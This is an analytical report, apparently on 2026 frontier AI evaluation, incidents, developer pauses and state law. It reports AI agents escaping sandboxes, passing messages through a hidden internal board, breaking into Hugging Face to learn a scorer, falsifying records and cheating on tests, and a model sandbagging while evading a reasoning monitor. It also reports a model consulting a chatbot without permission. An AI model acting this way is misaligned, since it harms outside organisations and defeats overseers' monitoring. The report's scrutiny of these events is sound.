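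METR still gave an opinion, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that Sol had reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) went further and placed Sol below the lower threshold, High. METR's opinion is compatible with that finding but doesn't confirm it, because a model below Critical could still be High.

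### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation served a genuine need or existed to see how the model would respond. If shown one transcript of each kind and asked which looked more like a test, the weakest models would be right about 76 per cent of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89 per cent. Guessing would be right half the time. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest did best.

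These figures show what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. They did not examine whether models act on what they notice, and they had to assume that the models answered honestly.

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent over an experimental training run. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic saw it rise from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are probably underestimates, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

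Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the model showed so much awareness of possible testing and Apollo had so little time. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100, a rate roughly two hundred times higher. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1 per cent of samples, and in 50.6 per cent at the highest reasoning effort.

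The tests might also make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in the test is real. The second possibility complicates the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra.

OpenAI has a good way to address this problem: it builds the test from real work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new version of the agent's last turn. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, the kind a reasonable user would strongly object to, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in only 9.6 per cent of these tasks. Among the tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol.

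This is better evidence than most artificial tests provide. But OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by judging each model's written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's did.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read it for signs of cheating or harmful intent. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers, including Pachocki, signed a paper that called this method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in Astra's chain-of-thought *monitorability*, which is how well a monitor can detect the model's misbehaviour from its chain of thought.

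Most of the decrease occurs because Astra writes less reasoning, sometimes none, and leaves out evidence that a monitor would need. When its reasoning is as long as Sol's, most of the gap disappears, though it remains in a few tests.

Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.5 or Sol. OpenAI measures this by giving models arbitrary rules for their reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters, and counting how often they comply. In passages of about a thousand *tokens* (words or pieces of words), GPT-5.5 complied 1.7 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent. A model with this much control may also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning.

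OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the answers Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI wrote that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions, so the result is not evidence that it has ever held back on its own initiative. But every capability test assumes that the model is trying, and OpenAI can no longer rely on reading the model's reasoning to check this.

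Monitors that also see a model's actions do far better against open sabotage, and specialised ones caught almost every case in OpenAI's tests. They are much less useful against deliberate underperformance, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that it can conceal only misbehaviour that needs little written reasoning. But Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could.

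OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra gained this control, but it is "quite confident" that the model's new architecture, a *looped Transformer*, is not the cause. This design runs its calculations through the same layers of the network repeatedly. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the design alarmed them, mainly because they expected other companies to copy it and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. That could happen even if OpenAI is right about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

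OpenAI says it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It hasn't published the limit, so nobody outside the company could tell if a model passed it.

In June, METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring. It reasoned that if OpenAI was catching and reporting these faults, OpenAI would probably catch worse ones too. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Three months later, OpenAI released Astra, which misbehaves much less in tests and reveals less in its reasoning. The most likely explanation may well be that OpenAI trained it better, and some of the evidence, such as Astra's refusal to attack the honeypots, comes from its actions rather than its reasoning. But a model that had learned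 to behave well only in tests could have produced much the same results.

### False alarms and "cannot rule out"

A test can also produce a false alarm, a finding of danger where there is little. This can happen when developers count refusals as correct answers or cheating as success. As a result, developers delay useful models, and their safeguards refuse legitimate requests from biologists and security engineers. If alarms keep proving false, people inside the company may also stop taking them seriously.

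Accepting many false alarms can still be right. If missing a real danger would be a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act on any probability of danger above about 1 per cent. For a weapon that might kill thousands, the ratio could be much higher.

This largely explains why "cannot rule out" has become a common finding. To rule out a dangerous ability, a developer would have to show that the model fails even when skilled people get the best from it. That is easy with a weak model. As models approach a threshold, they do well on more of the tests, and the remaining failures might be the testers' fault. The developer then has no proof either way, and can accurately say only that it "cannot rule out" the ability. OpenAI was in this position with Astra's cyber abilities in August, until further tests settled the matter. In biology, OpenAI treats Astra as High as a precaution,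 and says that studies of people working in real laboratories may eventually change that conclusion.

The phrase covers a 2 per cent chance and a 60 per cent chance equally well, and developers don't apply it evenly. OpenAI gave Astra no benefit of the doubt at the High level in biology. At the Critical level, it concluded that the model did not need the stricter treatment because it had fallen short on all four current tests, although the company regards such results as lower bounds. That conclusion is reasonable, given how far short Astra fell on most of the tests. But OpenAI had shifted the burden of proof at the level where a positive finding would have hurt the company more.

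### Dangers without an agreed test

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal AI law would require companies to evaluate their models for cyber and CBRN risks, loss of control, and progress towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that none of these has an agreed method of evaluation. OpenAI proposed that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, develop the methods later with the companies it would be assessing.

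Cyber and biology have plenty of tests, but experts disagree about which ones matter and what score should count as dangerous. The gap is worse for loss of control and self-improvement, for which Khan finds no accepted measurement. METR's time horizon is one of the better-known attempts to track progress towards automated research, but Sol's cheating made it unusable for that model, where it would have been most informative. Loss of control is harder still to measure because it depends on what a model would do with a real opportunity, which no responsible tester will provide.

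Developers' tests also tend to miss how agents behave in groups, because they usually examine one model at a time. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had worked together. OpenAI is now developing tests of how separate agents find and influence one another. It admits that none of its published measurements covers agents working for the same user within one Codex session, although it had already seen such agents communicate during internal testing.

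When there is no agreed test, two developers can reach opposite findings about similar models without breaking any rule. A regulator would struggle to show that either was wrong.

### The warnings that tests did give

Defenders of the present system can reply that these imperfect tests have produced real warnings. The tests led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical for cyberattacks and to strengthen its safeguards. METR's failed measurement showed how readily Sol cheats. The evidence that Astra has become harder to monitor comes largely from OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI included it in the system card's opening summary on launch day.

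This reply is right about tests that find a danger. Astra's discovery of two zero-days showed that the ability was real, whether or not the testers had used the best prompts or the model knew it was in a test. It's harder to say how often the tests work, because nobody can count the dangers they missed.

The reply is much weaker when a test result is reassuring, and OpenAI released Astra partly because of reassuring results. It found that the model was below Critical in biology, below High in self-improvement, and better aligned than Sol. The biology finding rests on scores that were mostly far below the threshold. The alignment finding is the least secure, because it depends on the behaviour of a model that often suspects it is being tested and whose reasoning has become harder to check. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the system card to say that seeing no failures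 in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

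## What have developers done when they found a danger?

In the summer of 2026, developers learned that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and several stopped some of their work without a regulator telling them to. Earlier that year, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, and critics had accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its own framework required.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

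Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, kept the capability thresholds but removed the obligation to pause when a model outruns its safeguards.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the first policy, gave another reason. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding such capabilities could have forced Anthropic into a commercially devastating slowdown while rivals kept building, and the people making that judgment worked for Anthropic. Karnofsky does not believe that the company made any unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

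If Karnofsky is right, a strict promise can make a company's tests less trustworthy, and dropping the promise may make the company somewhat more honest. But the company is then committed to doing less when it finds a danger. Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and let someone outside the company judge whether a model was dangerous, which would have addressed Karnofsky's concern but not Kaplan's.

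Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024. They argued that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate promises that cut into their returns. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, also criticizes how Anthropic responded to California's SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill and then, just before the law took effect, published a separate and much thinner document to comply with it. That document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, where Anthropic was free to withdraw them.

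### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classified as High for cyberattacks. The Midas Project alleges that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this classification also called for safeguards in case the model was misaligned and misbehaved, and that OpenAI released the model without adequate ones. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards". On page 29, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

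OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said the misalignment safeguards were meant only for a model that combined High cyber ability with *long-range autonomy*, roughly the ability to pursue a goal for a long time unsupervised. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading has some merit, since a model that can't keep going on its own has fewer chances to do harm unasked. But OpenAI also says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. A condition that nobody can test will trigger a safeguard only if the company chooses to treat it as met. OpenAI often does that with dangerous abilities it cannot rule out, but here it gave itself the benefit of the doubt. As Gallagher points out, no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships,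 so OpenAI's reading prevailed by default.

Clearer wording would not have been enough, judging by what happened at xAI. In August 2025 xAI published a framework with an unusually precise rule that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI, which had kept the power to decide which models the rule covered, said the threshold didn't apply because this was a coding model.

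Google's case is less clear. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. On 12 February 2026 it released a version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think users had been running the new model all along. It infers this from the timing, and Google's private evaluations could presumably confirm or refute it.

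### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July was much more serious. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents in separate sandboxes, with many of the usual safeguards switched off. Two models took part in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model was more heavily involved.

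The first signs of trouble came weeks earlier, on 26 May, when agents in training got unauthorised access to the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report. Around that time an internal team noticed some of this, and also saw an agent using an internal software server as a message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board again, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run.

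On 5 July, after the server crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it. The company resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July incident had not known about the message board or understood why it mattered.

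Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service and gained full control of at least one. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached any of its data.

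OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July and concerned a different target, its internal systems. A few hours later, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected, and on 20 July they matched these to the ones stolen in the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day. By 23 July it had, as far as it knew, shut down all work with the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped the model's training. But on 29 July it found another low-traffic version still running.

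Detection was partly at fault, but the main failure was OpenAI's decision on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, when it had an alert, an explanation and a chance to stop. The company concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also claims that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the claim is easier to make because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the breach.

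Outsiders could check part of this account. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and looked for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records that agents had successfully falsified, all on a small scale, so the agents had started to corrupt the evidence that investigators rely on.

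OpenAI chose the dates the investigators would cover and could redact anything that wasn't public. METR's assignment did not cover the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. It took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free credits to run its experiments. METR stood by its conclusions but admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had affected its judgement calls during drafting. Its work is good evidence of what the agents did, but the only explanation of why OpenAI's staff let the tests go on comes from OpenAI.

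### From act to disclosure

Four other incidents from 2026 help show whether OpenAI was unusually slow. One was an intrusion into a Medicare portal in June. In two others, an Anthropic model and a Google model each broke into three organisations during cyber tests. In the fourth, a research model at OpenAI consulted an outside chatbot without permission while trying to identify someone mentioned in a blog.

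| Incident | Act | Detection | Disclosure | Halt | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | To Hugging Face on 20 July; to the public on 21 July | Tests from 19–20 July; the main model's training on 25 July | From 11 July: 8 days to detection, 10 to public disclosure, 14 to the training halt |
| Medicare portal access | 18 June | – | To the government on 10 September | – | 84 days to telling the government |
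| Anthropic's breaches | From April | In a review of old tests, after 21 July | 30 July | A later pause in some training | 91 to 120 days from the first breach to disclosure |
| Google's breaches | May | – | 18 September | – | 110 to 140 days to disclosure |
| OpenAI model consults a chatbot | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | By 25 September | About two and a half hours after detection | 5 days to disclosure |

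The ranges for Anthropic and Google allow for the first breach having happened on any day of its month. OpenAI took ten days in the Hugging Face case, faster than the others, perhaps because the victim had already made the incident public.

Anthropic's case is worrying for a different reason, which is that the company didn't notice the breaches when they happened. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes how a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. In one breach the models stole data, and in another they planted malware. Anthropic found out only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review its records, which covered 141,000 test runs according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That is a point in favour of public disclosure, but it also means that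 the breaches might have stayed hidden if OpenAI had said nothing.

Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is true of Anthropic but less clear for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion on its own and found traces leading back to OpenAI. According to KTVU, Google disclosed its breaches after the Wall Street Journal started asking questions. A victim or a reporter can sometimes bring an incident to light, but neither has a right to inspect a developer's records.

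By September, OpenAI was noticing incidents much faster. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that its monitoring flagged the chatbot incident within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and the resulting confusion kept it going for about two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had set a rule that staff should pause work after its most serious alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this was one of those alerts, stopping the run took about five times as long as the rule allowed. The harm was slight, as the chatbot didn't identify the person, but the model wasn't attempting anything very serious.

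There are many smaller cases. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### OpenAI's two pauses

Developers did stop some work after these incidents. Each halt below was the developer's own decision, whereas the government shut down Anthropic's Fable 5.

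On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its agents' sandboxes, then let work resume piece by piece under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August and attributed it to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks.

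Fortune reports that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. If so, OpenAI acted on that commitment while its finding was still provisional. It deserves some credit for this, especially after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the pause, and estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

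Still, the pause was only partial. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer, until 28 August, but continued smaller training runs. It wrote in *Pacing our model development* that it had not paused all research, training or products for customers. Astra went on sale 16 days after the announcement.

The second pause followed the chatbot incident of 20 September and was broader, covering both reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

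OpenAI used some of that time to test its own defences. It had teams of agents try to break out of the sandboxes, and gave them source code and hints to make the test harder for the defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws, and says the agents never found an easy way to reach the internet without being detected by its monitors. It judged this good enough to restart. As Exame notes, the judgement is the company's own, and OpenAI accepts that future models may find other gaps.

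OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. Until then, anyone relying on its public statements could reasonably have thought the models were still idle. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood published the results of an earlier pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, The Straits Times reports. They had found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

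### Other halts and delays

On 2 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused some reinforcement learning after its own breaches. Anthropic's post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described a pause of several weeks, limited to higher-risk training environments. The company had also halted external cyber evaluations.

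At the end of September, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that OpenAI spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. This is the clearest case of a developer giving up a product because of how it behaved in tests, though OpenAI could still sell the original Astra.

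Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a cyber test conducted by Irregular, a security start-up. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta had delayed launching a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

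Anthropic took its largest step on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed *pre-training* its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and compliance, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research runs continue. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if progress on security is unsatisfactory in January.

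Anthropic may have had another reason for caution. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* mentions a November METR study that found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If METR measured progress roughly as Anthropic does, the company is close to the doubled pace that would cross its policy's threshold for automated research.

| Halt | What triggered it | Who decided, and who could reverse it | Could an outsider confirm it? |
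|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack; early evidence about Astra | OpenAI | Not from public information; METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's remedies |
| OpenAI's pause of 20 September to 1 October | A research model's unauthorised internet access | OpenAI | Not from public information; OpenAI announced the restart 22 days late |
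| Anthropic's paused training environments, announced 31 August | Breaches by its models during tests | Anthropic | Not from public information |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour; researchers' concerns | OpenAI | Yes for public release, no for use inside the company |
| Meta's delay of Muse, described in September | Safety and security concerns | Meta | Partly; a late launch is visible but the reason for it isn't |
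| Anthropic's pre-training delay, November to January or later | No incident, by its own account; a higher safety standard | Anthropic | Perhaps METR, which Anthropic agreed in October to let evaluate its models and safety practices |

Outsiders can check fairly easily that a company has withheld a release, because customers would notice if the model went on sale, but a training pause leaves almost no trace outside the company. Most of the 2026 incidents happened in training or testing, before release, so the halts that mattered most for safety were also the hardest to confirm.

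### Does competition explain it?

Suppose five companies contribute equally to some danger, and one stops. The danger falls by at most a fifth, and by less if that company's customers and engineers move to the other four. The company that stopped bears the whole commercial cost. Each company might prefer that all five stop, but each still has a reason to continue. Kaplan's defence of Anthropic's new policy rests on this reasoning. Hermle and Leicht add that even a company willing to bear this cost needs investors and computing suppliers who will let it stop.

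Events since July contradict the simplest form of this argument, that nobody will stop alone. OpenAI paused twice and shelved a model. Anthropic put off its next big training run within two weeks of a stock-market debut that raised $81 billion, when its shares had recently slipped below the offer price. Neither company waited for its rivals to agree to do the same.

A weaker claim, that competition keeps the stops short and partial, fits the evidence much better. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days. Both companies continued other research, and OpenAI kept selling its existing models. No developer gave up its leading product for months while a rival sold an equivalent, which would be a much harder test.

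OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop in July. Its agents had taken over part of the company's research infrastructure, and OpenAI couldn't safely run the next experiment until it regained control. A company with no competitors would probably have done the same. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint, because by Amodei's account nothing had gone wrong. UNN also reports that Anthropic has postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently suspended the general release of new ones. If the suspension lasts, it will be the strongest counterexample to the argument so far.

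Some of the worst decisions in these cases had little to do with competition. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the on-call staff let the June run continue because they feared falling behind Google. They seem not to have understood what they were seeing, and the people who had seen similar behaviour in May weren't handling the incident in July. Anthropic missed its breaches because nobody was looking for them. Slower competition wouldn't have ensured that the right person at OpenAI knew about the message board, though it might have given both companies more time to build proper monitoring.

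A rule that Anthropic announced with its November delay shows the effect of competition most clearly. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, so that each model doesn't immediately speed up work on its successor. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the gap to investors' demand for quick releases and the fear of falling behind. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, but he doesn't expect voluntary steps to be enough and thinks only a law can make the whole industry comply.

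## What does the law do when a developer breaks its own framework?

California law requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, and New York law will do the same from 1 January 2027. If the developer breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. But neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lets anyone block a release or halt a training run. A state that wants a court to change how a developer behaves has to rely on older, more general laws, as California did when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face.

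### What SB 53 leaves to the developer

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers two groups of companies. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Both must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, but only a large developer must publish a framework. The penalty clause also applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignores its duties seems to face no fine under the act.

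A framework has to address ten subjects, including how the developer sets its capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. In effect, the developer decides what to say about each required subject. It could apparently meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it will hire some when it sees a need.

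The developer can also rewrite the framework without anyone's consent. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it, and the act doesn't make clear which version binds the company in the meantime.

With each new model, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card published at launch, as OpenAI did with Astra. No official has to read the card before customers get the model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The act gives that office no power to inspect a developer or order it to do anything.

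A large developer violates the act if it fails to report a critical incident, publish or send a required document, or comply with its own framework. It also violates the act by making a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation.

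The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex suggests how hard such a case would be. OpenAI released the model about a month after SB 53 took effect, and said the wording of its safeguard rule was "ambiguous". Even if the act covered that rule, the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that OpenAI's reading was wrong, and the fine would have been small for a company of its size.

Developers might also respond to such a case by writing vaguer frameworks. It is much easier for the state to prove that a developer broke a precise promise, like xAI's numerical limit on lying, than a promise to "consider appropriate measures". Anthropic's compliance document is thin, as one would expect if the company had considered this.

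### Which incidents count

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Most incidents don't qualify under the act. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the act defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

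The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so it could be reportable only as deception. Some of the agents did falsify records, but lawyers could argue about whether the agents did so to get around OpenAI's controls, and whether this made a catastrophe materially more likely. SB 53 may therefore not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

Legislators narrowed the definition to answer the bill's opponents. According to the Assembly committee, they limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030. Illinois has since put an audit requirement in its own law.

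Employees who work on critical safety risks kept those protections. They can report a violation or a specific danger to the attorney general, and a court can order the company to stop retaliating against them. The act provides for no other kind of injunction, so a court can't use it to stop the company from selling a dangerous model that an employee has reported.

### The law that New York nearly had

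New York's legislature first passed a much stronger law. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The developer also had to keep enough detail about its tests for outsiders to repeat them. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction as well as a fine.

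Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They removed the ban and the injunction and cut the maximum fines by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

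Hochul had a point, since a developer can't easily predict what a judge will consider an unreasonable risk of a pandemic. But courts apply standards of reasonableness to doctors and drivers all the time. The legislature could have met her objection by making the standard more specific, but it removed the standard instead.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
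| Large developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $100 million spent on computing power to train frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Who writes the safety standard | The developer | The developer, subject to the ban on unreasonable risk | The developer |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people |
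| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue for it | The attorney general | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Court order against a release | None in the act | Yes | None in the act |

The original bill also defined an incident more broadly. Its definition included a model acting on its own initiative, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. The original bill would have been in force by then, and OpenAI would arguably have had to tell New York by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

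That assumes the law covered the models involved, which would have had to be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It also assumes OpenAI's staff would have understood what they had found. The ban on deployment would not have helped, because the bill's definition of "deploy" left out training and evaluation.

The amended act, in the text from the New York State Senate (2026), is close to California's but stricter in a few details. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each of the ten subjects. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical incident has occurred, so it can't wait for its own investigation to finish. But the act uses California's narrow definition of such an incident.

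A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the act. This requirement resembles a licence, but the act gives officials no power to refuse a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contact people. A developer that doesn't file can be liable for $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year.

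### New York's enforcers

New York has divided the work between two offices. One, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the state's financial regulator and handles registrations and incident reports. It has opened its online portal, according to the National Law Review (2026). It can make rules, including new reporting requirements, so developers may have to disclose more than the act now requires. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* puts the budget for carrying out the act at $10.4 million and reports that the office's first employee is a former general counsel of Theta Lake, a compliance company.

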